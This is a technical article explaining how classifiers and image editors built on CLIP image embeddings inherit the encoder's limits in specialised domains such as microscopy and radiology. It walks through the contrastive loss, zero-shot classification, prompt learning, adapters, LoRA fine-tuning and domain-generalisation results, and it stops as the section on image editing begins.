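# Reliance on CLIP image embeddings in classification and editing, and where it fails in specialised domains

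## What CLIP is and how other methods use its image embeddings

CLIP (Contrastive Language–Image Pretraining) is a pair of neural networks that OpenAI published in 2021. The image encoder turns a picture into a fixed-length list of numbers, and the text encoder turns a sentence into a list of the same length. OpenAI trained the two together on pictures and captions from the web until a picture and its caption produced similar lists.

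Others have since built classifiers, photo editors, image generators, data filters and quality scores on CLIP's image encoder, often without changing its weights. These systems inherit any gaps in the encoder's output. The gaps are seldom a worry for holiday photographs, but they are in specialised domains, meaning kinds of image that experts make or read and that are rare on the public web. Examples include radiographs, tissue slides and fluorescence micrographs, which show cells through a microscope with chosen parts stained to glow.

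### Embeddings and cosine similarity

An image embedding is a list of numbers that represents a picture. *Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of CLIP-style models from Meta whose embeddings have 1,024 numbers, or 1,280 in the largest model. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, holds 150,528 values, so the embedding loses most of the detail, and training determines which detail it keeps.

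A single number in the list usually means nothing that a person could name. The information lies in where one embedding sits relative to others, if each list gives the coordinates of a point in a space with a thousand or so dimensions. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings $v$ and $u$:

$$\cos(v,u)=\frac{v\cdot u}{\lVert v\rVert\,\lVert u\rVert}$$

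The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. CLIP scales every embedding to length 1, so the cosine is the sum of the products of matching entries. Because the image and text encoders output lists of equal length, the same sum can compare two images or an image with a sentence.

### How the two encoders learn

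CLIP's original training set held 400 million image-text pairs, which Radford, Kim and colleagues collected from public web sources for *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). They searched for text containing one of 500,000 terms. The terms were every word that occurs at least 100 times in English Wikipedia, common two-word phrases, the titles of frequently searched Wikipedia articles, and the entries of WordNet, a dictionary of concepts. To keep popular terms from dominating, the team took at most 20,000 pairs per term.

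The average is 800 pairs per term, so if each pair counts once, at most 4 per cent of the terms can have reached the cap. The cap limited the number of pairs for common concepts but did not add any for rare ones. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024), a study of data filtering with CLIP, notes that OpenAI has not released the dataset. Nobody outside the company can therefore count the radiographs in it.

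Training proceeds in batches. The computer draws $B$ pairs at random, encodes every picture and every caption, and computes the cosine similarity $s_{ij}$ between picture $i$ and caption $j$ for all $B\times B$ combinations. The loss, the number that training pushes down, is small when each picture is closer to its own caption than to any other caption in the batch, and each caption is closer to its own picture than to any other picture. Ruan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MicroCLIP*, a version of CLIP for microscopy, write it in a form equivalent to this:

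$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{2B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\left[\log\frac{e^{\alpha s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j}e^{\alpha s_{ij}}}+\log\frac{e^{\alpha s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j}e^{\alpha s_{ji}}}\right]$$

Each fraction is a softmax, which converts scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The first gives the probability of each caption for a given picture, and the second gives the probability of each picture for a given caption, which is why the loss is called a symmetric contrastive loss. The scale $\alpha$ is learned during training. It starts near 14 (its inverse, the "temperature", starts at 0.07), and Radford and colleagues capped it at 100.

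Suppose a batch has three pairs, with these invented similarities:

| | "our dog at the beach" | "vintage red car for sale" | "cells under the microscope" |
|---|---|---|---|
| photograph of a dog | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| photograph of a car | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| micrograph, stained red | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

With $\alpha=10$, the micrograph's scores are 1, 3 and 4, and their exponentials are 2.7, 20.1 and 54.6. Its own caption therefore gets a probability of 54.6 / 77.4, or 0.71, and the penalty is the negative logarithm of that, 0.35. For the dog and the car, the probabilities are 0.94 and 0.98 and the penalties are 0.07 and 0.02. Down the columns, the probabilities of matching each caption to its own picture are 0.96, 0.94 and 0.84, with penalties of 0.04, 0.07 and 0.17. The loss is the average of the six penalties, about 0.12. If all nine similarities were equal, it would be 1.10.

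The micrograph incurs the largest penalty because its embedding is too close to that of the caption about a red car. The next small weight update moves it away from that caption and towards "cells under the microscope". Xia and Liu (2026) summarise this procedure in their course slides, *CLIP → SigLIP 2*, as learning the diagonal of the batch.

In this batch, telling cells from dogs and cars is enough to bring the loss almost to zero, so training does not reward the encoder for registering which part of the cell glows. It would do so only if the batch held a second micrograph whose caption differed from the first one's only in that detail. Larger batches are more likely to contain such similar examples, which is one reason for their size. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 image-caption pairs, and Bolya and colleagues gave this reason for doubling their batch size to about 64,000.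 But a larger batch cannot help if the captions of all the micrographs are interchangeable.

CLIP's loss comes from ConVIRT, a 2020 method for learning from medical images and the text that accompanies them. Radford and colleagues describe CLIP as a simplified version of ConVIRT. The two differ mostly in the scale and source of their image-text pairs.

### Getting a label out of an embedding

Zero-shot classification uses no labelled pictures. The user writes one sentence per class, typically "a photo of a {label}", and the text encoder embeds each. A new picture gets the label whose sentence embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the picture's embedding. In the example in OpenAI's *CLIP* announcement, a photo of a pet is compared with "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat".

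The wording matters because web captions are rarely a single word and a bare label can be ambiguous. For example, ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, has one "crane" class for the machine and another for the bird. Radford and colleagues therefore adapted the sentence to the task ("a satellite photo of a {label}") and often averaged the embeddings of many phrasings, using 80 for ImageNet.

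This is a linear classifier, which multiplies each entry of the embedding by a weight for the class and adds up the products. The text encoder supplies the weights. A linear probe uses the same kind of classifier but fits the weights to labelled pictures, so it measures how well a simple rule can classify pictures from the embedding without using text. The k-nearest-neighbour test needs no fitting. It gives a picture the most common label among the $k$ labelled pictures with the closest embeddings.

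The linear probe and the nearest-neighbour test keep the encoder frozen, so its weights do not change. Fine-tuning instead continues to train the encoder on the new task. Radford and colleagues preferred the linear probe for evaluation because fine-tuning can hide failures of pretraining by correcting them.

A poor zero-shot result can come from either encoder. The image embeddings may not separate the classes, or they may do so while the text embeddings point in the wrong direction. A linear probe trained on the same image embeddings can distinguish these cases. If the probe succeeds, the problem is on the text side. If it fails even with plenty of labelled images, the image embeddings probably lack the information needed to separate the classes, or encode it in a form that a linear classifier cannot use.

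### Five ways to build on CLIP

1. As classifier features: a method feeds the embedding to a small classifier and trains only that classifier. *Foundation Models for Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2026) does so with several encoders to catch spoofed faces, such as a photograph held up to a camera.
2. As the target of an editing loss: an editing method changes a picture step by step so that its embedding moves towards a text describing the wanted result. StyleCLIP (2021) edits pictures from a face generator in this way.
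3. As input to an image generator: the generator receives a CLIP image embedding as its instruction for what to draw. OpenAI's DALL·E 2 (2022) first converts a caption into such an embedding and then produces a picture from it.
4. As a filter for training data: a data team computes the similarity between each web picture and its caption and discards the pairs that score low. LAION-2B, a public set of two billion pairs, went through OpenAI's CLIP in this manner, according to *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023).
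5. As a score for outputs: an evaluator grades a generated picture by its similarity to the prompt. CLIPScore (2021) began as a grade for machine-written captions and now serves for generated pictures too.

Multimodal language models, which accept pictures as well as text, extend the first use. A language model replaces the small classifier, and a connecting layer converts the encoder's output into a form the language model can process. These systems usually take the encoder's separate outputs for small patches of the picture, which hold more local detail than the single embedding. In *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) built 210 such systems from 70 image encoders and three language models. They kept the image encoder frozen and trained the connecting layer first, then the connecting layer and language model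 together.

CLIP's failures are easier to detect in classification than in editing, filtering or scoring. A classifier trained on CLIP embeddings learns from labelled images of the domain, so it can use a faint signal if the embedding contains one, and its error rate on held-out labelled images will show when the embedding lacks one. Editing, filtering and scoring rely directly on cosine similarity, without such a check. If CLIP gives healthy and diseased tissue nearly the same embedding, a score based on that embedding will rate a correct edit and a useless one almost the same.

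### The encoders in use in 2026

OpenAI's original CLIP weights are still widely used. Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models, has listed 28.8 million downloads for the ViT-L/14 version, against 398,000 for one of the larger replicas from OpenCLIP, an open-source project that repeats OpenAI's training method on public data. *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning* (2022) describes OpenCLIP models trained on up to two billion LAION pairs, and LAION's *OpenCLIP DataComp* collection holds models trained on a second public dataset. Unlike OpenAI's training data, these datasets are open to inspection, but OpenCLIP is not fully independent of OpenAI, whose CLIP model was used to select the LAION pairs.

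Google's SigLIP 2, from Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025), in *SigLIP 2*, changes the loss. It builds on *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training* (2023), which replaced the softmax with a separate yes-or-no decision for every combination of picture and caption:

$$-\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\log\frac{1}{1+e^{\,z_{ij}(-t\,s_{ij}+b)}}$$

Here $z_{ij}$ is 1 for a true pair and −1 otherwise, $t$ plays the same role as $\alpha$, and $b$ is a trained offset that accounts for there being many more mismatched pairs than true ones. The batch of three above would give nine decisions, three of which should be "yes". Each decision is independent of the others, so the loss does not need to be normalised across the whole batch.

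The newest widely discussed general encoder is TIPSv2, also from Google. In *TIPSv2* (2026), Cao, Chen and colleagues trained it on far fewer images with better captions. SigLIP 2 has become a base for further work, and *When Does Sharing Work?* (2026) extends its recipe to video and sound.

| Encoder | Training data | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP | 400 million web pairs chosen by search terms; unreleased | softmax contrastive |
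| OpenCLIP | public LAION sets (up to 2 billion pairs) or DataComp | softmax contrastive |
| SigLIP 2 | WebLI: 10 billion pictures, 12 billion captions, 109 languages; 90 per cent of training pairs from English pages | sigmoid, plus captioning and locating objects, plus image-only losses in the last fifth of training |
| Perception Encoder | 5.4 billion web pairs, then 22 million videos with machine-written captions | softmax contrastive, with a small added term that makes features stable when patches are missing |
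| TIPSv2 | 116 million filtered WebLI pictures, each with its web caption and machine-written ones | softmax contrastive plus image-only losses throughout |

Image-only losses could in principle matter for expert images, because they can teach an encoder visual structure that no caption mentions. In SigLIP 2, one copy of the encoder receives a crop of the picture, or the picture with half its patches blanked out, and learns to reproduce what a second copy outputs for the full picture, without using a caption. However, the encoder can learn such structure only from the kinds of picture in its training set, and the training sets of all five families are still mostly web pictures with accompanying text.

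### Three meanings of "unrepresentative"

Critics often say that CLIP's pretraining is unrepresentative of some domain. This can be taken to mean that the pretraining pairs do not teach the encoder the distinctions that people in that domain need to make. The claim depends on both the data and its use, so the same web data can represent dog breeds well and cell organelles badly. Critics may be referring to any of three different faults.

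The simplest explanation is that the pretraining data contain few such images, which can be remedied by adding more of them. This scarcity is measured by concept frequency, the number of pretraining pairs that contain a given concept. OpenAI acknowledged when announcing CLIP that it generalises poorly to images its training set did not cover, and gave handwritten digits as an example.

A second problem is that few captions name what experts see. A caption such as "cells under the microscope" may be true, but it leaves out what a biologist wants to know. Ruan and colleagues had this problem when they built a training set for fluorescence microscopy. Most of the available images had no descriptive caption, so the team wrote text for them at three levels: the name of the cell structure and cell line, background biology, and the visible pattern. To describe the visible pattern, they gave a language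 model that accepts images both the picture and its expert label. Without the label, a captioning model can add only what it already recognises. More images with equally vague captions would therefore help little. A linear probe may still succeed where zero-shot classification fails, if the encoder separates the classes by appearance without linking them to their names.

The remaining fault is that some captions do not describe their images. Radford and colleagues found that many titles in an older photo collection were camera filenames, and many descriptions were exposure settings. Cao and colleagues show a photograph of a blue car whose web caption is a string of wallpaper keywords and meaningless codes. In a specialised domain the error can be subtler, such as a scan labelled with the wrong disease. Vague captions do not train the encoder to separate two classes, whereas wrong captions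 train it to match images with text that does not describe them. Adding more pairs from the same source adds more of these errors.

A CLIP-based filter can remove some of these pairs, but its accuracy is limited by its embeddings. It has a fair chance of catching a garbled caption on a web photograph. But if it cannot tell two diseases apart, it will pass a plausible but false diagnosis for a tissue slide as readily as the true one. It may also discard a correct but highly technical caption because the words were rare in the text encoder's training data, which would worsen the shortage of expert captions.

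## How classification methods inherit the limits of CLIP embeddings

Neither a CLIP-based filter nor a classifier built on a frozen encoder can act on a difference that its embeddings do not capture. The proof for classifiers takes one line and also shows which methods avoid the limit.

### The information argument

A classifier built on CLIP embeddings computes a label $g(f(x))$, where $f(x)$ is the embedding of image $x$ and $g$ can be any rule, such as a linear classifier, a large neural network or a lookup table. If two images have the same embedding, $g$ gives them the same label. If one shows healthy tissue and the other diseased tissue, $g$ must get at least one wrong. Training $g$ further can't fix this, because it doesn't change the embeddings.

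Now suppose that 100 slides share one embedding and 70 of them are healthy. The best possible rule calls all of them healthy and is right 70 times. Averaging over all embeddings gives a ceiling for every $g$, where $X$ is a random picture and $Y$ its true label:

$$P\big(g(f(X))=Y\big)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_y P(Y=y\mid f(X))\Big]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_y P(Y=y\mid X)\Big]$$

The best possible classifier built on the embeddings can never be more accurate than the best possible one built on the original pixels, because the encoder computes the embedding from the image alone and so cannot add information about the label.

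A classifier that uses only CLIP embeddings cannot separate images whose embeddings are identical, but two different slides almost never match in all of the thousand or so numbers in an embedding. In practice, the embeddings of two classes differ by very little. A linear classifier with weights $w$ gives two embeddings $v$ and $u$ scores that differ by at most $\lVert w\rVert\,\lVert v-u\rVert$, and two unit-length embeddings with a cosine similarity of 0.99 are only 0.14 apart. Large weights can magnify that gap, but they also magnify everything else that varies in the same direction, such as the strength of the stain. Finding that direction also takes enough labelled images. When people say that CLIP has "lost" a distinction, they usually mean that the difference between the classes is small compared with the variation within each class.

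### A two-dimensional example

Imagine embeddings of two numbers instead of a thousand. Since every embedding has length 1, each is a point on a circle, and a single angle describes it. Pictures of class A lie at 10 degrees and pictures of class B at 20 degrees. The text encoder puts the name of class A at 60 degrees and the name of class B at 70. The cosine similarities are:

| | name of A (60°) | name of B (70°) | zero-shot label |
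|---|---|---|---|
| picture of A (10°) | 0.64 | 0.50 | A |
| picture of B (20°) | 0.77 | 0.64 | A |

The two class names define a boundary at 65 degrees, far from any picture, and every picture falls on the A side. With equal numbers of each class, zero-shot accuracy is therefore 50 per cent. A linear classifier with its boundary at 15 degrees labels every picture correctly, so the image embeddings do separate the classes, and the zero-shot errors come from the position of the text embeddings.

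If the images of both classes lie at 10 degrees, no classifier that uses only the angle can do better than chance. Real cases fall between perfect separation and chance. If the angles in each class follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 degrees, centred on 10 degrees for class A and 20 for class B, a boundary at 15 degrees classifies 84 per cent of images correctly. With the same spread but centres only half a degree apart, the best boundary classifies 52 per cent correctly.

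CLIP's zero-shot classifier is a linear classifier on the image embedding, so the best linear classifier is at least as accurate. Radford and colleagues therefore treat a fully supervised linear probe as a rough upper bound on zero-shot accuracy, which was 10 to 25 points lower on most of their datasets.

The bound is rough partly because a probe has to estimate its weights from labelled pictures. *Tip-Adapter* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports that a probe trained on 16 labelled pictures per class ("16 shots") reached 56.1 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, against 60.3 per cent for zero-shot CLIP. The bound also holds only for pictures like those used to train the probe. In *Learning to Prompt for Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2021), a probe trained on ImageNet photographs reached 19.1 per cent on sketches of the same objects, against 33.3 per cent for zero-shot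 CLIP.

### Prompt learning

If the text embeddings are in the wrong place, one remedy is to move them. Zhou and colleagues introduced CoOp (Context Optimization), which replaces the words "a photo of a" with trainable vectors. The prompt for each class becomes

$$[V]_1[V]_2\cdots[V]_M[\text{class name}]$$

where each $[V]$ is a list of 512 numbers that takes the place of a word, and $M$ is usually 16. Both encoders stay frozen. Training sends the classification error on a few labelled pictures back through the text encoder and adjusts only the $[V]$ vectors.

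In the circle example, CoOp could move the text vectors for the two class names to 10 and 20 degrees, if the text encoder can produce those angles, and accuracy would rise from 50 to 100 per cent. If the image embeddings of both classes lie at 10 degrees, CoOp cannot separate them. The resulting classifier still has one text vector per class, so it is linear in the image embedding and also cannot be more accurate than the best linear classifier.

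Zhou and colleagues tested CoOp on 11 datasets. With 16 shots, it beat hand-written prompts by more than 45 points on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images with ten land-use classes, and by more than 20 on a texture dataset. On ImageNet the gain was under 5 points. A plain linear probe did about as well as CoOp on the satellite images and the textures. The image embeddings therefore already separated the satellite classes, but the text embeddings of the class names did not match them well.

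CoOp's learned prompt vectors are hard to interpret. Zhou and colleagues looked up the nearest real words and found a few plausible ones, such as "fluffy" and "paw" for a dataset of pets, but the full sequences made no sense. The vectors may also fit the training classes too closely. *Conditional Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports that they do not carry over well to other classes in the same dataset. It proposes CoCoOp, in which a small network produces an extra prompt vector for each picture from the image feature vector, as *CoPL* (2023), a later prompt-learning paper, describes. This makes the classifier nonlinear, so a linear probe no longer sets an upper limit on its accuracy. But the picture still enters only through $f(x)$, so the classifier cannot use information that $f(x)$ lacks.

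MaPLe, another prompt-learning method, inserts trainable vectors inside the image encoder as well as the text encoder, which changes the image embedding itself. *Mind the Discriminability Trap in Source-Free Cross-domain Few-shot Learning* (2026), which adapts CLIP to crop-disease, satellite, skin and chest images, groups MaPLe with the methods that alter the visual branch and CoOp with those that alter the text branch.

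### Adapters and caches

The alternative is to leave the text where it is and move the image embeddings. Gao, Geng and colleagues (2021), in *CLIP-Adapter*, put a small network with two layers behind the frozen image encoder and blend its output with the original embedding:

$$f^{*}=\alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}(f\,W_1)\,W_2+(1-\alpha)\,f$$

Training sets the weights $W_1$ and $W_2$, ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and $\alpha$ controls how much of the original embedding is kept. In the circle example, the adapter could rotate both groups of image embeddings by 50 degrees to align them with the embeddings of their class names. ReLU also lets it bend the space, so it can separate classes that a straight boundary can't. But the adapter's only input is $f$, so it can't recover information that $f$ lacks.

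With 16 shots, Gao and colleagues gained 20 to 50 points over zero-shot CLIP on five datasets, the most on EuroSAT. They gained little on pets and food, where zero-shot CLIP was already good. CoOp's gains followed largely the same pattern.

Tip-Adapter, from Zhang and colleagues, needs no training. It stores the embeddings of the few labelled pictures in a matrix $F$ and their labels in a matrix $L$, and scores a new picture by adding two terms:

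$$\text{scores}=\alpha\,e^{-\beta(1-fF^{\top})}L+fW^{\top}$$

The second term is ordinary zero-shot classification, with the class-name embeddings in $W$. In the first term, $fF^{\top}$ contains the cosine similarity between the new picture and each stored one. Each stored picture adds to the score for its own label, by an amount that shrinks as the similarity falls, and $\beta$ controls how fast it shrinks.

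With one labelled picture of each class stored and $\beta=5$, the earlier picture of class B at 20 degrees is misclassified when $\alpha=1$ and classified correctly when $\alpha=2$. The text scores are 0.77 for A and 0.64 for B. The stored A picture, 10 degrees away, has a weight of 0.93, and the stored B picture has a weight of 1. These weights are multiplied by $\alpha$ and added to the text scores, which gives totals of 1.69 for A and 1.64 for B when $\alpha=1$, and 2.62 for A and 2.64 for B when $\alpha=2$.

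Zhang and colleagues recommend a large $\alpha$ when the new pictures are far from what CLIP saw in pretraining, so on expert images the prediction should depend mostly on the stored pictures. But their votes come from a nearest-neighbour comparison in CLIP's embedding space. If that space does not put diseased slides nearer to other diseased slides than to healthy ones, the votes carry no information about the disease at any $\alpha$.

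On ImageNet with 16 shots, using the smallest CLIP image encoder, ResNet-50, Zhang and colleagues reported:

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| zero-shot CLIP | 60.3 | none |
| linear probe | 56.1 | 13 min |
| CoOp | 63.0 | 14 h 40 min |
| CLIP-Adapter | 63.6 | 50 min |
| Tip-Adapter | 62.0 | none |
| Tip-Adapter with trained $F$ | 65.5 | 5 min |

Researchers still use these methods as baselines. *PhaseCLIP* (2026) compares a new method for satellite images with zero-shot CLIP, CoOp, CoCoOp, MaPLe, CLIP-Adapter and both versions of Tip-Adapter, all on the same CLIP encoder. Sharing an encoder makes the comparison between adaptation methods fair, but it reveals little about whether the encoder suits the domain, because all the methods that keep it frozen would miss the same distinctions.

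### Descriptions written by a language model

Specialised classes often have names that are rare in web captions, so one alternative is to describe what the class looks like. Menon and Vondrick (2023) popularised a version of this for everyday objects. A language model lists visual features for each class, and each feature goes into a prompt of the form "{class name}, which has {feature}". The score for a class is the image's average similarity to that class's prompts.

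*Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names* (Gare, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the features contribute. On ImageNet, with the ResNet-50 version of CLIP, accuracy was 55.3 per cent with the class name alone and 59.5 per cent with the class name and features. With the features alone, it fell to 15.5 per cent. That is well above the 0.1 per cent expected from guessing among a thousand classes, but most of the accuracy depended on the class name. *Real Classification by Description* (2024) reports an even larger gap, of almost 70 points, between descriptions with and without the class name.

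Even the four points the features added may have little to do with their content. Roth and colleagues (2023) had already found that random words work as well as the features if the class name stays in the prompt.

Some of the errors come from the language model, which lists features without access to the images. It lists "red" for strawberries, but every strawberry in a test set of pencil sketches is colourless. To separate these errors from CLIP's own, Gare and colleagues kept the same list of features but used labelled ImageNet images to choose five for each class. Accuracy without class names rose from 15.5 to 19.4 per cent. A larger list raised it to 23.8 per cent, and removing the five-feature limit, with 16 labelled images per class, raised it to 45.5 per cent. CLIP embeddings therefore do capture many nameable features, but the language model's choices did not help much.

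Expert images are hard to classify when the text encoder represents the class names poorly. Gare and colleagues report one example, iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs whose classes are scientific species names. Zero-shot CLIP scored 3 per cent. Replacing the names with features raised this to 7.25 per cent. The features were chosen, using a few pictures per class, from a list of about 600 general-purpose words mostly meant for describing people. A better vocabulary might raise the score further. But a description only helps if the text encoder places its words near the right pictures, and it may represent a phrase like "spiculated margin" as poorly as the name of the tumour.

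Descriptions also do not correct CLIP's tendency to rely on colour. The same researchers collected pictures of fruit and vegetables in unusual colours, such as yellow aubergines, which CLIP tended to classify as something yellow, like a lemon. Zero-shot accuracy was 81.0 per cent on ordinary pictures and 51.3 per cent on these. Feature prompts raised both figures by about four points, so the gap stayed about the same.

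### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model first scores an image on concepts that people can name, then predicts the label from only those scores. This appeals to doctors because they can see, for example, that the model detected an irregular border, and disagree. The original versions needed people to annotate the concepts in the training images. Other versions avoid this by getting a list of concepts from a language model and scoring each concept by the cosine similarity between its text embedding and the image's embedding.

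If the rows of a matrix $T$ are the text embeddings of the concepts, the concept scores are $Tf(x)$, and a linear layer $W$ on top gives $WTf(x)$. This is still a linear classifier on $f(x)$, but its weights are restricted to combinations of the concept vectors, so it cannot be more accurate than the best unrestricted linear classifier on $f(x)$.

Gare and colleagues measured how much accuracy a classifier loses when it uses feature scores instead of the full embedding. With full ImageNet training data, a linear probe on the embedding reached 73.1 per cent accuracy, and a probe on 1,024 feature scores reached 71.1 per cent. When they replaced the features with random strings, accuracy was still 65.4 per cent. A thousand arbitrary directions keep most of the information in the embedding, so a concept bottleneck can be quite accurate even if its concepts mean nothing. A radiologist needs separate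 evidence that the score for "irregular border" rises when borders are irregular before trusting a high score.

### The objection that zero-shot accuracy understates the embeddings

Most of the poor results above are zero-shot, and zero-shot accuracy is a bad measure of what an embedding contains. Using the same image encoder, Gare and colleagues got 55.3 per cent with class names and 73.1 per cent with a probe. On EuroSAT, 16 labelled images per class raised accuracy by 45 points without changing the image encoder. A low zero-shot score on a medical dataset is therefore weak evidence that the image encoder fails to capture features of the disease.

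The information argument still holds despite this objection, because it concerns only the image embedding $f(x)$, not text. The objection does mean that a failed probe is stronger evidence than a failed prompt that the embedding lacks the needed information. But information that prompts miss is only useful to someone with labelled images to find it, and people often choose CLIP because they have none.

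The highest accuracy a method can reach also depends on which CLIP output it uses, since the single embedding is a summary of the patch outputs. Gare and colleagues removed the summarising step from one CLIP model and compared each patch with the features chosen for an animal, leaving out its name. The map this produced showed where the animal was in the image. A multimodal language model that receives the patch outputs can therefore, in principle, be at least as accurate as a classifier that uses the single embedding. However, the patch outputs come from the same pretraining, so they may not capture the differences that the embedding misses.

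### Changing the encoder

Fine-tuning replaces the encoder $f$ with a new function of the pixels, so the upper limit set by the old $f$ no longer applies. The new encoder can learn to keep information that the old one discarded, because that information is still in the image.

Fine-tuning CLIP's whole image encoder takes more data than people usually have. When Zhou and colleagues did this with 16 pictures per ImageNet class, accuracy fell from 58.2 to 18.3 per cent. The encoder had far too many weights to train on so few pictures, and the training badly damaged features that had worked.

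Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, limits the damage by limiting the change. It keeps each large weight matrix $W$ and adds the product of two thin ones, so that a layer computes

$$h=Wx+\gamma BAx$$

where only $A$ and $B$ train. For a matrix of 768 by 768, which has 589,824 weights, an update of rank 2 has 3,072. Zanella and Ben Ayed (2024), in *Low-Rank Few-Shot Adaptation of Vision-Language Models*, applied such updates throughout both of CLIP's encoders. Their method, CLIP-LoRA, beat the prompt and adapter methods they compared on 11 datasets, with the same settings for all of them, and trained on 16-shot ImageNet in 50 minutes against CoOp's two hours on the same hardware.

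The advantage seems to hold for images very different from web photographs. *Reviving In-domain Fine-tuning Methods for Source-Free Cross-domain Few-shot Learning* (2026) reports that adapter methods generally beat prompt methods on distant domains and that LoRA has the highest average. Its explanation is that, on these domains, the part of the image encoder that collects information from the patches to form the summary attends mostly to itself and takes in little of the picture. LoRA corrected this better than MaPLe did. If that is right, the fault on distant domains is inside the image encoder, which CoOp and Tip-Adapter do not change.

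Most benchmarks cannot show how much a few images teach CLIP about a new class, because CLIP probably saw their classes in pretraining. In *Rethinking Few Shot CLIP Benchmarks*, Kravets, Chen and Namboodiri (2025) tried to remove the classes first by shrinking the weights that matter much more for one dataset than for others. They did this for seven datasets, one at a time, including dogs, birds, cars and aircraft, with little loss of accuracy on other data, and then ran 13 existing few-shot methods. Averaged over 1 to 16 shots, CoOp's accuracy fell from 71.4 to 15.3 per cent and CLIP-LoRA's from 74.9 to 19.2. Even with 16 shots, CLIP-LoRA reached only 30.4 per cent. This suggests that even a method that can update the encoder can depend almost entirely on what the encoder learned in pretraining.

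The researchers' own method, SEPRES, fell much less, from 75.4 to 56 per cent. It trains prompts inside the model and a correction to each class's final text embedding. With 16 shots, it got 76.9 per cent on classes that CLIP had supposedly forgotten. It seems unlikely that 16 pictures per class taught the model that much. More plausibly, unlearning broke the link between pictures and names but left much of the model's ability to tell the classes apart visually.

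Kravets and colleagues' own check supports the same conclusion. They trained small CLIP models on ImageNet without any birds and compared them with models that had learned birds and then unlearned them. SEPRES reached 17.5 per cent accuracy on birds with the models that had never seen them and 34.7 per cent with those that had unlearned them, so relearning was clearly easier than learning. The researchers consider the two conditions similar, which is true for many of the older methods. The models were only about 50 per cent accurate on the classes they did know, so the exact numbers mean little for full-size CLIP.

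### Domain generalisation and pretraining alignment

The largest test of whether fine-tuned models still rely on pretraining comes from domain generalisation. There, a model trains on several kinds of picture, such as clip art, paintings and product photographs, and then has to recognise the same objects in a kind it has not trained on, such as ordinary photographs. Most recent methods fine-tune CLIP's encoder, so the information argument does not apply to them.

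In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2025) asked whether the gains of these methods depend on how well CLIP had already matched each test picture to its label. They used an OpenCLIP model pretrained on 400 million LAION image-text pairs. Before any fine-tuning, they computed the cosine similarity between the embedding of each picture in five standard datasets and that of "a photo of a {label}".

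They discarded pictures with a similarity below 0.15, where they found many wrong labels, and above 0.40, where the label often appeared as written text in the picture. They split the rest into well-aligned and poorly aligned pictures at 0.21, where accuracy began to climb steeply. They trained all methods on the full datasets and split only the test pictures. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the five datasets.

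| | Well aligned | Poorly aligned |
|---|---|---|
| zero-shot OpenCLIP | 79.0 | 48.1 |
| plain fine-tuning on the training domains | 71.1 | 47.0 |
| best domain generalisation method | 84.7 | 57.2 |
| fine-tuning that includes the test domain | 91.0 | 75.8 |

The last row is a reference for what the model could do with labelled pictures of the right kind. The best method on well-aligned pictures, CLIPood, came within about 6 points of it, but the best result on poorly aligned pictures was almost 19 points short. That result came from combining two older techniques, one that keeps the model's features close to CLIP's and one that averages its weights over the course of training.

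Teterwak and colleagues conclude that current methods mostly exploit features from pretraining and learn few new ones that generalise. The table supports a slightly milder conclusion. The best method gained 9 points over zero-shot CLIP on poorly aligned pictures and 6 on well-aligned ones, so the model did learn something from fine-tuning where it was weak. But the poorly aligned pictures also left far more room for improvement, and the method closed about a third of the gap to the reference on them, compared with about half on well-aligned pictures.

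Having similar pictures in the pretraining data mattered less. Teterwak and colleagues also split the test pictures by their similarity to the closest LAION picture, and on four of the five datasets the two halves differed by less than 9 points. Some test pictures even had exact duplicates in LAION. Vague or wrong captions could explain why similarity did not matter more.

Poorly aligned pictures may simply be harder to classify, which is a serious problem for the view that the alignment gap is inherited from CLIP. Even the model trained on the test domain fell from 91.0 to 75.8 per cent accuracy on them, a drop of 15 points compared with 27 for the best methods. Many of these pictures show the labelled object small in a cluttered scene. Some labels are also still wrong, including 12 per cent of those sampled from the 0.15 to 0.20 alignment range in one dataset of office and household objects.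 The researchers also repeated the test on two datasets with DINOv2, an encoder trained on pictures without captions. On the office and household objects, it fell from 87.4 to 58.9 per cent, almost the same drop as OpenCLIP's (90.7 to 60.0). They attribute this to the similar web data used to train both encoders, but difficulty would explain it equally well.

Dependence on CLIP embeddings is clearest in the dataset least like ordinary web photographs. It consists of pictures from automatic wildlife cameras, often dark and with the animal half hidden, and the test pictures come from cameras in a new location. On the poorly aligned pictures, zero-shot OpenCLIP got 4.5 per cent and the best method 24.9 per cent, while training that included pictures from the test location got 83.2 per cent. Label errors are common here too, at about 23 per cent in the sampled range, but they can hardly explain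 the 58-point gap. The same encoder could learn to recognise these animals from labelled pictures taken at the test location, but labelled pictures from other cameras were a poor substitute.

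## How image editing methods depend on CLIP

Unlike image classification, image editing seldom has labelled test images that reveal errors. When a user asks for green lipstick on a face, for example, the method creates a new picture, and there is usually no correct version to compare it with. Since 2021, researchers have often used CLIP in place of a correct version, because it can compare any picture with any sentence.

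Image editing methods use CLIP in four ways: to compute a loss that steers an image generator, to provide an embedding from which a generator produces an image, to filter the image pairs used to train an editor, and to score the results.

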